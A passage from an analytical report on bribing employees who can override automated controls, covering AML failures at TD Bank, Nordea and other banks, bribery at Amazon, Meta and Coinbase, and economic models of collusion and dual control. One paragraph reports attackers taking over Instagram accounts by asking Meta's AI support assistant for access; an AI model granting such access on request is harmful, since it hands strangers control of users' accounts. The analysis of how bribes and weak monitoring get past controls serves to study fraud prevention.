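TD Bank left these problems unfixed in large part to save money. Senior executives expected every department to keep its costs level from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US AML work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief AML officer referred in an email to the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed roughly flat. When managers met that August to plan for 2020, they listed several monitoring projects as "opportunities to reduce expenses".

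Every alert costs money because somebody has to review it. From 2014 to 2022 TD Bank added no new scenarios and removed at least nine, and it made the few other changes almost entirely to produce fewer alerts. Some of this may have been sensible, since a consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on high-risk customers. But a bank needs testing to know which alerts it can safely remove, and TD Bank had practically stopped doing it. Between 2018 and 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

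In October 2021 a colleague told the AML group's lead technologist that criminals would see the bank as an "easy target", partly because its scenarios were so old.

Keeping closures cheap was even more useful to launderers, because it let them go on using accounts that the bank already wanted to shut. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom TD Bank had decided were too risky to keep made a further $5.16 billion of transactions while they waited for it to close their accounts. The accounts of David's network and of the main network sending money to Colombia handled $168 million after such a decision. Together these networks moved about $513 million through the bank, so the late transactions were equivalent to about a third of the total. (The true share may be smaller, because "transaction activity" could count the same money once when it arrived and again when it left.)

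Those two networks did bribe staff, but ordinary customers also waited months, so the bribes don't seem to explain the delays. When money moved after a closure decision, the bank had already noticed the problem but had too few people to carry out the decision.

### Nordea's archived alerts

The clearest recent evidence about alerts comes from Denmark, where Copenhagen District Court fined Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, 155 million kroner (roughly $23 million) on November 9, 2026, for breaking AML law between 2012 and 2015. Prosecutors had asked for 6.6 billion kroner. The court's summary, reported in Jyllands-Posten's *Nordea får millionbøde i sag om brud på hvidvaskregler* (2026), supports a much narrower conclusion than the original charges did.

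The court found that Nordea had neglected its duty to monitor transactions because it had archived more than 200,000 alerts. As a result, the authorities did not hear about suspicious transactions in time. NSK's *Anklageskrift* (2024), the indictment from Denmark's National Special Crime Unit, alleges that the bank archived alerts in bulk once a week without examining them because it lacked resources. Prosecutors counted 133,698 archived alerts in 2014, about 2,600 a week, and another 78,364 by June 10, 2015, about 3,400 a week. At 30 to 45 minutes each, a first review of the 2014 alerts would have kept 38 to 57 analysts busy all year.

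Prosecutors also alleged that Nordea's monitoring software had inadequate scenarios, but the court decided that they had not proved this. The proven failure was that people did not examine what the software had flagged.

The other conviction concerned six money-transfer or currency-exchange companies that bought €85 million in 200- and 500-euro notes from Nordea. NSK says Denmark's financial intelligence unit had warned in 2010 that the 500-euro note was mainly used for crime. The court found Nordea grossly negligent for failing to examine its sales to five of the companies, but not for its sales to the sixth, which was not a Nordea customer. This was a failure of human attention and didn't involve the archived alerts.

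The court acquitted Nordea on five of the seven counts. The largest of these alleged that the bank had failed to examine the transactions of 25 foreign customers, worth over 24 billion kroner. Prosecutors said that Nordea had closed 90 alerts on 16 of these customers without examining them within a reasonable time, but the court held that prosecutors had not proved a breach of the law as it then stood. The case is not grounds for counting the 24 billion kroner as laundered money. The court also dismissed parts of the indictment because they did not describe the alleged offences well enough.

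Several observers saw the Nordea judgment as a victory for the bank, according to Hagemann-Nielsen and Muff's *Nordea brød loven* (2026). The judgment is final because neither side appealed. B.T.'s *Anklagemyndigheden dropper anke af Nordea-dom* (2026) reports that the state prosecutor, Jens-Christian Bülow, still disagreed with the acquittals but said it would be difficult to strengthen the evidence about events more than ten years old.

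Nordea argued that controls can be worse than they should be without being illegal. One of its lawyers told the court that a bank could always do more, according to B.T.'s *Storbank slår tilbage i sag med bødekrav på 6,6 milliarder* (2026). This argument seems to have worked for most of the charges. But Nordea had earlier paid $35 million to settle a separate case in New York, and its chief compliance officer said then that the bank had "underestimated" how complex preventing financial crime was and what resources it required, according to Claims Journal (2024).

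The indictment does not mention a bribe. The Paypers' *Nordea charged by NSK for breaching AML regulations* (2024) reports that the crime unit found no grounds to charge any individual over the foreign customers' transactions. A launderer whose payment set off one of the archived alerts had no need to bribe an analyst, because no analyst was going to look at it. This may be another reason why bribed alert analysts don't appear in court cases.

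### Older cases

Several other banks have admitted failures like those at Nordea and TD Bank. Some of these failures started as mistakes, and others were deliberate attempts to reduce the work.

#### Errors at Commonwealth Bank and NatWest

In 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that accepted up to A$20,000 in cash at a time, counted it and credited it to an account immediately. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more. Between November 2012 and September 2015 the bank failed to send 53,506 of these reports on time, covering about A$625 million. The main cause was a coding error, which left a new type of machine deposit out of the reporting system. The bank's monitoring software also did not work properly on more than 770,000 accounts for various periods. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty.

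David had to hand his cash to tellers who could have named him on a form. Someone using one of these machines had no teller to bribe and no need to bribe one. Replacing tellers with machines can therefore make laundering easier, even though it removes the opportunity for bribery.

Several people at the British bank NatWest had a chance to stop the laundering. Cockerill (2021) set out the facts when she sentenced the bank in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*. In 2011, NatWest turned down an application from Fowler Oldfield, a gold trading company, because of the risk. A relationship manager resubmitted it with more information, and the bank's Central Exceptions Unit approved the account on condition that the manager watch it closely and carry out an extra review after six months. No document shows whether that review took place.

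NatWest expected to handle no cash for Fowler Oldfield and thought the company's turnover would be about £15 million a year. Over five years the company deposited about £365 million, about £264 million of it in cash. At the peak it deposited up to £1.8 million in cash a day.

The monitoring software recorded cash delivered to the bank's cash centres as cheques, so the rules for cash deposits did not apply. For most of the relationship the bank had no specific rules for cheques, and at times it switched off the ones it had, for example because they raised too many alerts. The system had no special rules for high-risk customers until March 2016.

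Controls that applied only to high-risk customers wouldn't have covered Fowler Oldfield for much of the time. In December 2013, one month after the company began depositing large amounts of cash, a bank-wide exercise to update customers' risk ratings cut its rating from high to low. The bank could never say exactly why, but it had earlier changed the company's listed business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", which may have been enough to lower the rating. Cash deposits rose from £148,760 in November 2013 to £2,353,156 in June 2014.

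NatWest made these changes by accident, though a launderer would have paid well for any of them. The relationship management team could have corrected them, but it accepted the company's explanation for the cash without properly checking it. GRC World Forums reports that NatWest was fined £264.8 million and that the judge found no "deliberate flouting of the rules or any criminal intent".

The Central Exceptions Unit is as close to a true exception-handler as any of these cases. It could accept a customer whom the normal process had rejected, and it did so on the honest but mistaken recommendation of a colleague who wanted the business.

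#### Deliberate limits at U.S. Bank and Rabobank

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, U.S. Bank, based in Minneapolis, deliberately limited its monitoring between 2009 and 2014 by capping the number of alerts its software could raise. (U.S. Bank is the bank's actual name, whereas "U.S. Bank 1" in the Danske case is a label for a bank that prosecutors did not name.) It based the cap on how many staff it had to review the alerts. A well-run bank first decides which activity needs review, then hires enough people to review it.

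A cap on alerts is harder to notice than a backlog of unread ones. Investigators could count Nordea's unread alerts years later, but U.S. Bank's software never raised the alerts above its cap, so an outsider would have seen a review team that was keeping up with its work. The bank's parent also admitted, in the statement of facts it accepted from the U.S. Department of Justice, that the bank had not monitored Western Union transfers made at its branches by non-customers.

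U.S. Bancorp (2018), the parent company of U.S. Bank, put the total penalties at $613 million. Geoffrey Berman, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said the bank had run its AML programme "on the cheap", according to American Banker's *Regulators fine U.S. Bank more than $600M for AML errors*.

TD Bank executives knew of a February 2018 case that matches this one, although the charges against TD Bank don't name the other bank. One of them assured an oversight committee that TD Bank always compared such cases with its own processes. She criticised the other bank for abandoning its threshold tests, but TD Bank had effectively stopped its own by the start of 2018.

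Rabobank's Californian subsidiary kept a "Verified List" of customers whose activity staff had already looked into. Later alerts about these customers needed no further review, even if their transactions changed dramatically. Managers encouraged staff to add more names. The subsidiary hid the weaknesses in its programme from its regulator. In 2018 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the regulator and forfeited more than $368 million.

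Customers could easily have offered bribes for a place on such a list, because it would have dealt with every later alert. The guilty plea did not involve any such bribe, though, and since managers were pushing staff to lengthen the list, many customers must have got onto it without paying.

### Did the bribes matter?

There is a strong argument that managers helped launderers far more than bribed employees did. The jewelry network moved about three times as much money as the accounts that TD Bank's five insiders opened for the Colombian traffic. Switching off the cash scenarios prevented more than 400 alerts on two networks, only one of which is known to have bribed anyone. No teller could have switched off those scenarios or halted referrals across a group of branches. If this is right, TD Bank would have remained highly vulnerable to money laundering even if it had dismissed every corrupt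 employee in 2019.

Alternatively, weak controls may have made the bribes so cheap. If TD Bank's monitoring had worked, giving branch staff gift cards would not have been enough. David would also have had to get past the analysts reviewing his alerts and the people deciding whether to close his accounts, all of whom would have wanted money and might have turned him in. Because the controls were so weak, he mainly needed cooperation at the counter. That help could have been useful and still had a low price, because he could easily have found someone else to provide it.

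Prosecutors similarly say of the Colombian scheme that TD Bank's failure to manage the risk from its own employees contributed to the bribery, and that its AML leaders could reasonably have foreseen this. The main Colombian network had accounts at several banks, but it withdrew about 70% of its money from TD Bank accounts, where weak controls helped it get cards with or without a bribe.

These explanations are compatible, and each fits some of the cases better. The jewelry network and Nordea's archived alerts are good evidence that launderers often do not need a bribe. In the Colombian scheme, the bribes probably did matter because they bought reliable help. These cases alone are a poor basis for estimating how often bribes matter, because authorities bring cases against banks with serious failures of their own, where launderers have the least reason to pay anyone.

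The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a bank improves its software. If bribes were mostly incidental, better monitoring should reduce laundering without creating much new bribery. If weak controls were keeping bribes cheap, the remaining launderers should offer larger bribes, and offer them to the analysts and other staff who can overrule the software. The claim about automation implies the same shift. Neither TD Bank before 2023 nor Nordea in 2014 is a good test of this, because both let so much through that launderers seldom needed to influence such staff. TD Bank's new monitoring could eventually provide a test if investigators compare whom launderers try to bribe there now with whom they bribed before.

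## Bribed staff who handle exceptions in other automated services

Large online companies are a better place than bank branches to look for staff bribed to make exceptions. Their software makes many of the decisions about customers, and certain staff can reverse them. Amazon and Meta have both caught workers misusing that power, and the Amazon case led to guilty pleas. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, criminals paid support staff for customers' data rather than to reverse decisions.

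### Reinstating suspended sellers at Amazon

More than half the goods on Amazon's website come from independent merchants, and Amazon suspends merchants who sell unsafe or counterfeit products or manipulate reviews. According to the indictment in the main bribery case, *United States v. Rosenberg* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), algorithms help control suspensions, search rankings and limits on warehouse space. Several teams of staff can also suspend merchants. To get back on the site, a merchant may have to submit a "plan of action" explaining what went wrong and how they will fix it. Authorised employees and contractors have software tools for reviewing these plans and reinstating merchants.

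In September 2020, prosecutors in Seattle charged six consultants to Amazon sellers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) alleges that they had paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors since 2017. These insiders reinstated dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and household electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. Some approved baseless appeals they had helped write. The reinstated sellers and products went on to bring in more than $100 million in revenue, though the sellers' profit must have been much smaller.

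According to EcomCrew, a trade site for Amazon sellers, a seller seeking reinstatement submitted the appeal at an agreed time, when a bribed employee was on shift and could take the case. One reinstatement took less than a day. In an email quoted in the indictment, a consultant named Joseph Nilsen told another, Ephraim Rosenberg, that "they" wanted $5,500 for each reinstatement, and he suggested adding $1,000.

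Launderers don't know which alert analyst will get a case, but the Amazon consultants had solved this problem. Insiders had given them stolen information about employees' roles and contact details, and the indictment alleges that they used it to recruit people with valuable access to Amazon's systems. A bribed employee could then pick up the right case, so it didn't matter that most of the staff were honest. A bank that let analysts choose their own alerts would be open to the same method.

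The prices are less certain. At $5,500 each, $100,000 would pay for only 18 reinstatements, yet the charges describe benefits to hundreds of seller accounts. Many of the bribes must have bought cheaper favours, or the true total was much higher. The prosecutors' total is best read as a minimum, because one defendant, Rohit Kadimisetty, alone admitted responsibility for $100,000 in bribes (IRS, 2022). SupplyChainBrain, summarising a 2018 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that brokers in Shenzhen charged between about $80 and more than $2,000 for services that included restoring banned accounts. EcomCrew reports having seen price lists that put a typical reinstatement in the tens of thousands of dollars. If that is right, middlemen often kept more of the money than the insiders did.

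#### What Amazon did about it

Amazon began an internal investigation in May 2018. By the end of that year it had fired several of Kadimisetty's contacts in India, and he left the scheme, but others continued. Nishad Kunju, who lost his job in seller support in Hyderabad in about August 2018, became a consultant and paid bribes to his former colleagues. Another defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, responded to a firing by recruiting more employees, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. This suggests that many employees had the access he needed.

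The FBI and the IRS investigated the scheme, and Amazon (2020) said that it had supported them. In Bloomberg's *Amazon Ex-Employee Charged by U.S. in Merchant Bribery Plot*, the company added that it had systems to detect suspicious activity by employees and sellers. It is unclear from this statement whether, beyond such monitoring, Amazon changed who could reinstate a seller or required a second person to approve the decision.

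The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees* reports that Nilsen and his fiancée, Kristen Leccese, admitted conspiring to pay bribes for reinstatements. The central allegation therefore no longer rests on the indictment alone. By September 2023 a judge had sentenced all five defendants based in the United States, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Nuhanovic got 20 months in prison, Nilsen 18 and Kadimisetty 10, while Rosenberg and Leccese got probation with home confinement. Kunju was still a fugitive in India.

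The Amazon case is the closest match so far to the claim about automation, because the bribed employees overruled a control that had worked. The nearest equivalent in the bank cases is the unblocking of cards at TD Bank, but the public papers give no price for unblocking one. The Amazon match is imperfect because both algorithms and staff suspended sellers, and the charges don't separate the two. Where a person had made the original decision, the consultants were paying one employee to overrule another.

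### Meta's account-recovery tool

Most people locked out of Facebook or Instagram try an automated reset or contact the parent company, Meta, by phone or email, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta disciplined or fired over two dozen employees* (2022). Meta's workers could instead fill in a form in an internal system called Oops (Online Operations), which SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly fires employees for account takeovers and accepting bribes* (2022) describes as a tool for special cases such as friends, family, business partners and public figures.

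In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over user accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. An internal investigation had uncovered the abuse. SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022) notes that some of them were contractors who guarded Meta's buildings and had access to Oops, the company's internal account-recovery tool. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* says the bribes ran to "thousands of dollars". Several companies told the Journal that they charged users for access to insiders. Rolling Stone India (2022) reports that some workers charged users to get back into their accounts, while others took over accounts and sold them back to their owners.

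The evidence is weaker than in the Amazon case because it comes mostly from one newspaper's sources and no court has tested it. The figure of two dozen covers everyone Meta disciplined for misusing accounts, so the number who took bribes could be much smaller.

A guard at an office door has no need to restore strangers' accounts, so Meta could have withdrawn the guards' access with little disruption. Instead of narrowing to a few staff, the power to make exceptions had spread well beyond the people whose job it was to make them.

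Unlike a bank's launderers, some of the people who paid Meta insiders only wanted their own accounts back. EcomCrew reports that some Amazon sellers who follow the rules also buy the company's internal notes on their accounts, to protect themselves against arbitrary suspensions. When an automated system makes mistakes and the official appeal fails, innocent people have a reason to pay an insider. A company that reduced its wrongful suspensions would presumably shrink this part of the market, even if it caught no corrupt employees.

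Meta has since given AI more of this work. In June 2026 it confirmed that an AI tool had exposed more than 20,000 Instagram accounts by failing to verify email addresses properly during password resets, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the attackers got into accounts largely by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. They did not need to bribe an employee, just as launderers using Commonwealth Bank's cash machines did not need to bribe a teller.

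A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. That should make an employee who can still restore accounts worth more to a wrongly banned user. It is unknown whether users now pay such employees more, or more often.

### Customer data at Coinbase

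On May 11, 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have its customers' data and demanded money not to release it. In a filing with the US securities regulator four days later, Coinbase (2025) said the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in overseas support jobs to collect the data, which included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. Weiss and Roberts (2025) called the breach the biggest security incident in the company's history.

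The bribed Coinbase support agents could view customers' accounts but could not take money from them, and they had no access to passwords or private keys. There was no automated decision for them to reverse. Because the agents could not move the money, the criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency.

The best-known price comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the support agents. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports the allegation that conspirators received $200 for each picture of a customer's account. White cites a report that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year, so 25 pictures would have matched a year's pay. The complaint also alleges that one worker in Indore, India, took as many as 200 pictures in a day, worth $40,000 at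 that rate. One picture of each affected customer's account, for more than 69,000 customers, would have cost the criminals about $14 million. That total is hard to believe, and the $200 rate probably applied to only some of the pictures, if it is accurate at all.

TaskUs denies the allegations. It says it found only two employees who stole data, whereas the complaint describes a conspiracy that included team leaders and operations managers. TaskUs fired 226 staff in Indore in January 2025, but that is not a count of the staff who took bribes. The amount the criminals made is not public. Coinbase's early estimate of $180 million to $400 million covers its costs of dealing with the breach and repaying customers, not the criminals' takings.

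In the months before the email, Coinbase's security monitoring had detected staff looking at data without a business reason, and the company had fired them. Coinbase concluded that the incidents were part of a single campaign only after the demand arrived. According to the lawsuit, the first thefts took place in September 2024, about three months earlier than Coinbase had stated.

The company refused to pay the $20 million the criminals demanded and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It also ended its relationship with TaskUs. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that it was opening a support centre in the United States, spending more on detecting insiders, and adding identity checks for large withdrawals from flagged accounts. Those checks may not help much against this fraud, because a deceived customer can still pass them.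 The compulsory scam warnings Coinbase introduced at the same time address the problem more directly. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

### Paying for a reversal or for information

The reported prices cover both reversals and information. A reversal affects one account, but information can be copied, resold and used against many people, and the employee who supplies it does not need the power to make decisions.

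| What the money bought | Company | Reported price | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement of a suspended seller | Amazon | $5,500, plus a $1,000 mark-up | Reversal |
| Reinstatement of one seller in especially deep trouble | Amazon | $200,000, paid by the seller | Reversal |
| Access to a user's account | Meta | "Thousands of dollars" | Reversal |
| Internal notes and other confidential information | Amazon | Over $18,000 to one employee | Information |
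| Inside information for a seller and for resale | Amazon | Over $20,000 to one employee | Information |
| Pictures of customers' accounts | Coinbase | $200 each, allegedly | Information |

In the Amazon case, Rosenberg bought internal notes on why Amazon had suspended his clients, which the clients could use to write better appeals, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023). An honest employee might then reinstate a seller without knowing that a colleague had sold the notes. Leonardo Ayala's offer at TD Bank to find out what it would take to lift a block could have worked similarly.

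Consultants could also turn the automated controls against other sellers. The Hans India reports that, for $5,000, they would buy a competitor's products and leave complaints that they knew would trigger a suspension. Nobody inside Amazon had to corruptly approve the suspension. Requiring a second person to sign off on reinstatements would not prevent this kind of attack, because it depends on knowing what triggers the controls.

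### Did automation increase the bribery?

The Amazon case proves that people buy and sell the right to override a company's decisions, and the reports about Meta suggest the same. Neither shows that automation made such bribery more common, because none of the sources on these three companies compares the rate of bribery per customer before and after automation. The Amazon charges start in 2017, when algorithms were already helping to run the marketplace.

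Without that comparison, growth and low pay explain much of the Amazon case as well as automation does. SupplyChainBrain links the bribery in China to a rapid rise in the number of sellers and to employees' relatively small salaries. Automation may also have changed which staff were bribed without increasing bribery. If staff had decided every suspension, a seller could have bribed the person making the first decision instead of the one hearing the appeal.

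Better detection could also make bribery look more common. Coinbase found its insiders because its systems could show that they had opened records without a reason, which would have been much harder to detect with paper files.

Meta comes closest to a before-and-after case for automated account recovery, but its figures cover workers disciplined over misused accounts in 2022 and accounts exposed by a software flaw in 2026, so they can't show whether bribery rose or fell. The case does show that handing account recovery to software can remove the need for a bribe while making accounts easier to steal.

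## What economic theory says about bribing the last human check

Economic theory can show which factors decide whether a bribe is worth offering and taking, but it can't supply the missing figures on bribery before and after automation. Automation changes several of these factors at once, and some of the changes work against the criminal.

### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

The best-known model of this problem is in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. An owner hires an agent to do a job that may be easy or hard. The owner sees only the output, so an agent with an easy job can pretend that it is hard, make little effort and still collect the pay meant for a hard one. Δ is the agent's gain from this pretence.

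The owner also hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the job is easy and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the owner sees the proof, the agent loses Δ, so the agent would pay the supervisor up to Δ to hide it.

Let *s* be the reward that the owner pays the supervisor for handing over proof. If Δ is $100 and *s* is $60, any bribe between $60 and $100 leaves both the agent and the supervisor better off than an honest report would. Only when *s* reaches $100 is there nothing left for them to bargain over. Honest reporting therefore requires

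*s* ≥ Δ.

Rewards of this size are expensive, so the owner may prefer to reduce Δ. In Tirole's model, the owner does this by demanding less output from agents who say their job is hard. This wastes some of their effort but makes it less profitable to pretend the job is hard. TD Bank's lower limits on cash withdrawals in Colombia work similarly, though they somewhat inconvenience honest customers.

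In a bank, the customer is the model's agent and the alert analyst is its supervisor. The model describes hiding evidence, so it fits an analyst who clears a suspicious alert better than a teller who forges information by recording a false owner. It also assumes that the bank's owner wants to know the truth, but an owner that profits from suspicious customers, as Danske did in Estonia, has little reason to pay for evidence.

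A criminal can also pay a supervisor not to look in the first place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Monitoring software makes looking much cheaper, so it should make this kind of bribe less of a problem for the payments it covers.

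### When a bribe is possible

Banks don't normally pay an analyst a reward for each correct report. An honest employee keeps a job, and a corrupt one risks losing it. A deal between a briber and an employee is possible when

*G* > *q*(*W* + *F*) + *m*.

- *G* is the briber's gain from the employee's help, after the briber's own costs and risks.
- *q* is the chance that someone catches the employee.
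- *W* is the value of the job to the employee, over and above the next best job, including future pay and any pension.
- *F* is the penalty on top of losing the job, such as a fine or prison, expressed in money.
- *m* is the moral cost: the amount it would take to overcome the employee's reluctance to do something wrong.

The right-hand side is the smallest bribe the employee would accept, and *G* is the largest the briber would pay. Bargaining sets the bribe between these two amounts. A briber who can easily turn to someone else will pay close to the minimum.

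*G* includes only what the bribe adds, so it was zero for the alerts that Nordea archived unread. Tougher sentences for launderers can increase *G*, since an employee's silence then saves the launderer from a worse punishment. Garoupa and Jellal therefore argue in *Information Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that the harshest available penalty for the original crime is not necessarily the best. A harsher penalty makes collusion more likely, so the government has to spend more on catching corruption.

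The condition also helps explain the small bribes at TD Bank. Suppose losing his job and going to prison was as bad for Leonardo Ayala as losing $300,000. Even with no moral reluctance, he would have accepted his bribes of a little over $6,000 only if he thought his chance of being caught was about 2% or less. He badly underestimated the risk, but an employee's decision depends on the risk he or she perceives.

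Threats like those against the Danish savings-bank adviser make refusing costly too, which can push the smallest acceptable bribe down to nothing.

#### Higher pay as a defence

*W* comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which proposed monitoring enforcers and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. In a two-period example, an employee can take a bribe *b* in each period and faces only dismissal if caught. To deter the bribe in the last period, the job must pay *b*/*q* more than the alternative, because an employee who risks losing that premium with probability *q* expects to lose *b*. The same premium also deters bribery in the first period, because an employee dismissed then would never receive it. A good pension can therefore discourage bribery throughout a career.

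Pay is a poor defence against bribery if the chance of getting caught is low. For a bribe of $50,000, *b*/*q* is $1 million if *q* is 5% and $200,000 if *q* is 25%. Ortner and Chassang (2017) reach the same result in *Making Corruption Harder*, using a model that leaves out *F*. An employer can make up for low pay with better detection, or for weak detection with higher pay, but no salary is high enough to deter bribery if there is no detection.

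### What automation changes

Suppose a launderer would earn $50,000 from getting a large sum through a bank, and that for each employee *W* + *F* is $300,000 and *m* is $5,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the same project can help or hinder a briber.

| Control | Briber's gain | Employees to bribe | Chance of catching each | Smallest total bribe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
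| Three clerks check by hand, with poor records | $50,000 | 3 | 5% | $60,000 | No |
| Software checks and one employee can override it, with poor records | $50,000 | 1 | 5% | $20,000 | Yes |
| The same, with good logs that someone reviews | $50,000 | 1 | 20% | $65,000 | No |
| The same logs, but one override lets through five times as much | $250,000 | 1 | 20% | $65,000 | Yes |

In this example, replacing three clerks with one employee who can override the software makes bribery worthwhile, which is consistent with the claim about automation. Bribery stops being worthwhile if good logs raise the chance of detection, *q*, to 15%. But if a single override lets through five times as much money, *q* would have to be almost 82% to prevent the bribe. Limiting how much money one override can release may therefore work better than improving the logs.

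Logs raise *q* only if someone uses them, and TD Bank did not use the payment records that could have exposed its insiders. Logs also work better against snooping, as at Coinbase, than against corrupt decisions to clear alerts, because those decisions can look honest.

Automation can also make a corruptible employee harder to find. If 1% of analysts would take a bribe, a team of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, and a team of 20 has an 18% chance. The bank can also afford to pay a small team better. Paying each employee an extra $20,000 a year costs $200 million a year for 10,000 employees but only $400,000 for 20. The bank may not pay this premium, though, since many banks automate partly to save money.

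The net effect therefore depends on how the bank automates. The claim is most plausible where automation leaves one employee on ordinary pay able to release large sums, and nobody reads the logs.

### One corrupt employee or two

Many banks require two people to approve an action, a rule called dual control. Simple arithmetic explains its appeal. Suppose that each of TD Bank's 1,100 or so branches has one employee with the power a launderer needs, and that 1% of such employees are corruptible. The launderer can expect about 11 corruptible employees across the network. The chance that there are none is 0.99 to the power of 1,100, or about 1 in 63,000.

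Now suppose that two particular people in the same branch must agree, and that each is corruptible independently of the other. Both would then be corruptible in only 1 pair in 10,000. Across 1,100 branches, the chance of at least one such pair is about 10%, whereas with a single signer per branch, the bank is almost certain to have at least one who is corruptible.

The launderer still has to find an employee who will take a bribe. If one employee in a hundred would, finding the first would take about 100 approaches on average, and anyone who refused might report the offer. This may be part of the appeal of gift cards, which a customer can pass off as a thank-you if the employee objects.

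#### When colleagues collude

The calculation for pairs depends heavily on the two employees being independent, and colleagues rarely are. They have the same manager, cover for each other and learn what the other will tolerate. A corrupt employee can also recruit a colleague at much less risk than a stranger could. At Amazon, Nishad Kunju bribed people he used to work with.

Keep the 1% chance for the first employee, but let the second be more likely to go along if the first is corrupt:

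| Chance that the second goes along if the first is corrupt | Chance of a corrupt pair in at least one branch |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

So even a modest tendency to go along with a colleague removes most of the protection. An honest second employee who signs whatever a trusted colleague puts in front of them has the same effect as a corrupt one, and the launderer has to pay only one bribe.

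Dual control is also much weaker when the first employee can choose who provides the second signature. If a branch has ten employees and any two of them can approve the action, it has 45 possible pairs. With the original 1% and full independence, the chance that at least one of the 1,100 branches contains two corruptible people rises from 10% to 99%.

A bank can avoid this by having software send each request to a randomly chosen approver in another branch. Suppose that 1% of approvers are corruptible, and that the honest ones refuse every corrupt request and report half of them. A corrupt employee who keeps trying has about a 2% chance of getting an approval before being reported. This works only if the honest approvers have enough independent information to recognise a bad request, which Danske's client committee in Estonia lacked.

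### Testing the person who checks

Adding a second checker raises the question of who checks that person. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), a draft of an article published in 2012, answers it with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann. She hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night and report any mismatch. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to compare them, but if she pays a bonus for finding mismatches, he can invent some to earn it.

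Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of getting paid. Ann already knows the right answer, so she doesn't need anyone else to check him.

In the formal version, an owner sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk and pays the monitor for correctly reporting what the worker did. If monitoring takes effort worth $1 and the worker is told to work with probability μ, the monitor gets 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking. When μ is 90%, these payments are $1.11 and $10. A monitor who always reports work without looking expects $1, as does one who always reports shirking. A monitor who looks every time expects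 $2. The extra $1 just covers the effort, so slightly higher payments would make looking the better choice. The reward for reporting shirking has to be larger because shirking is rare, and a lazy monitor would otherwise never report it.

Real organisations already do much the same thing. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and retailers hire mystery shoppers. A bank could mix invented cases in with its real alerts and see which of the invented ones each analyst clears.

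This would catch analysts who clear alerts without reading them, but it probably wouldn't catch one who had taken a bribe. The launderer would tell the analyst which account to protect, and the analyst could pass every test by handling all other cases honestly. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because the worker can tell the monitor what instruction the owner gave. A more elaborate set of payments removes the worker's reason to reveal the instruction for free, but with only one worker it cannot stop the monitor from buying it.

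Offering staff fake bribes is a better test for bribery. Rahman describes police departments that gave officers chances to take money and watched what they did. If one in four people offering bribes to bank staff were an investigator, *q* would be at least 25%. If getting caught cost an employee $300,000 through the lost job and the penalty, no employee would accept less than $75,000, far more than TD Bank's insiders charged. Employees would have to know that such tests took place, but not which offers were tests. The list of tests would become worth buying, so the bank would have to restrict it to very few people.

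### Making the price of a bribe unpredictable

Ortner and Chassang propose making it hard for the briber to know how much to offer. In their model, a criminal who knows what an employee stands to lose can offer just enough. If employees have different amounts to lose and the criminal can't tell who has more, an employee may refuse a low offer, while an offer high enough for everyone may cost more than the crime is worth.

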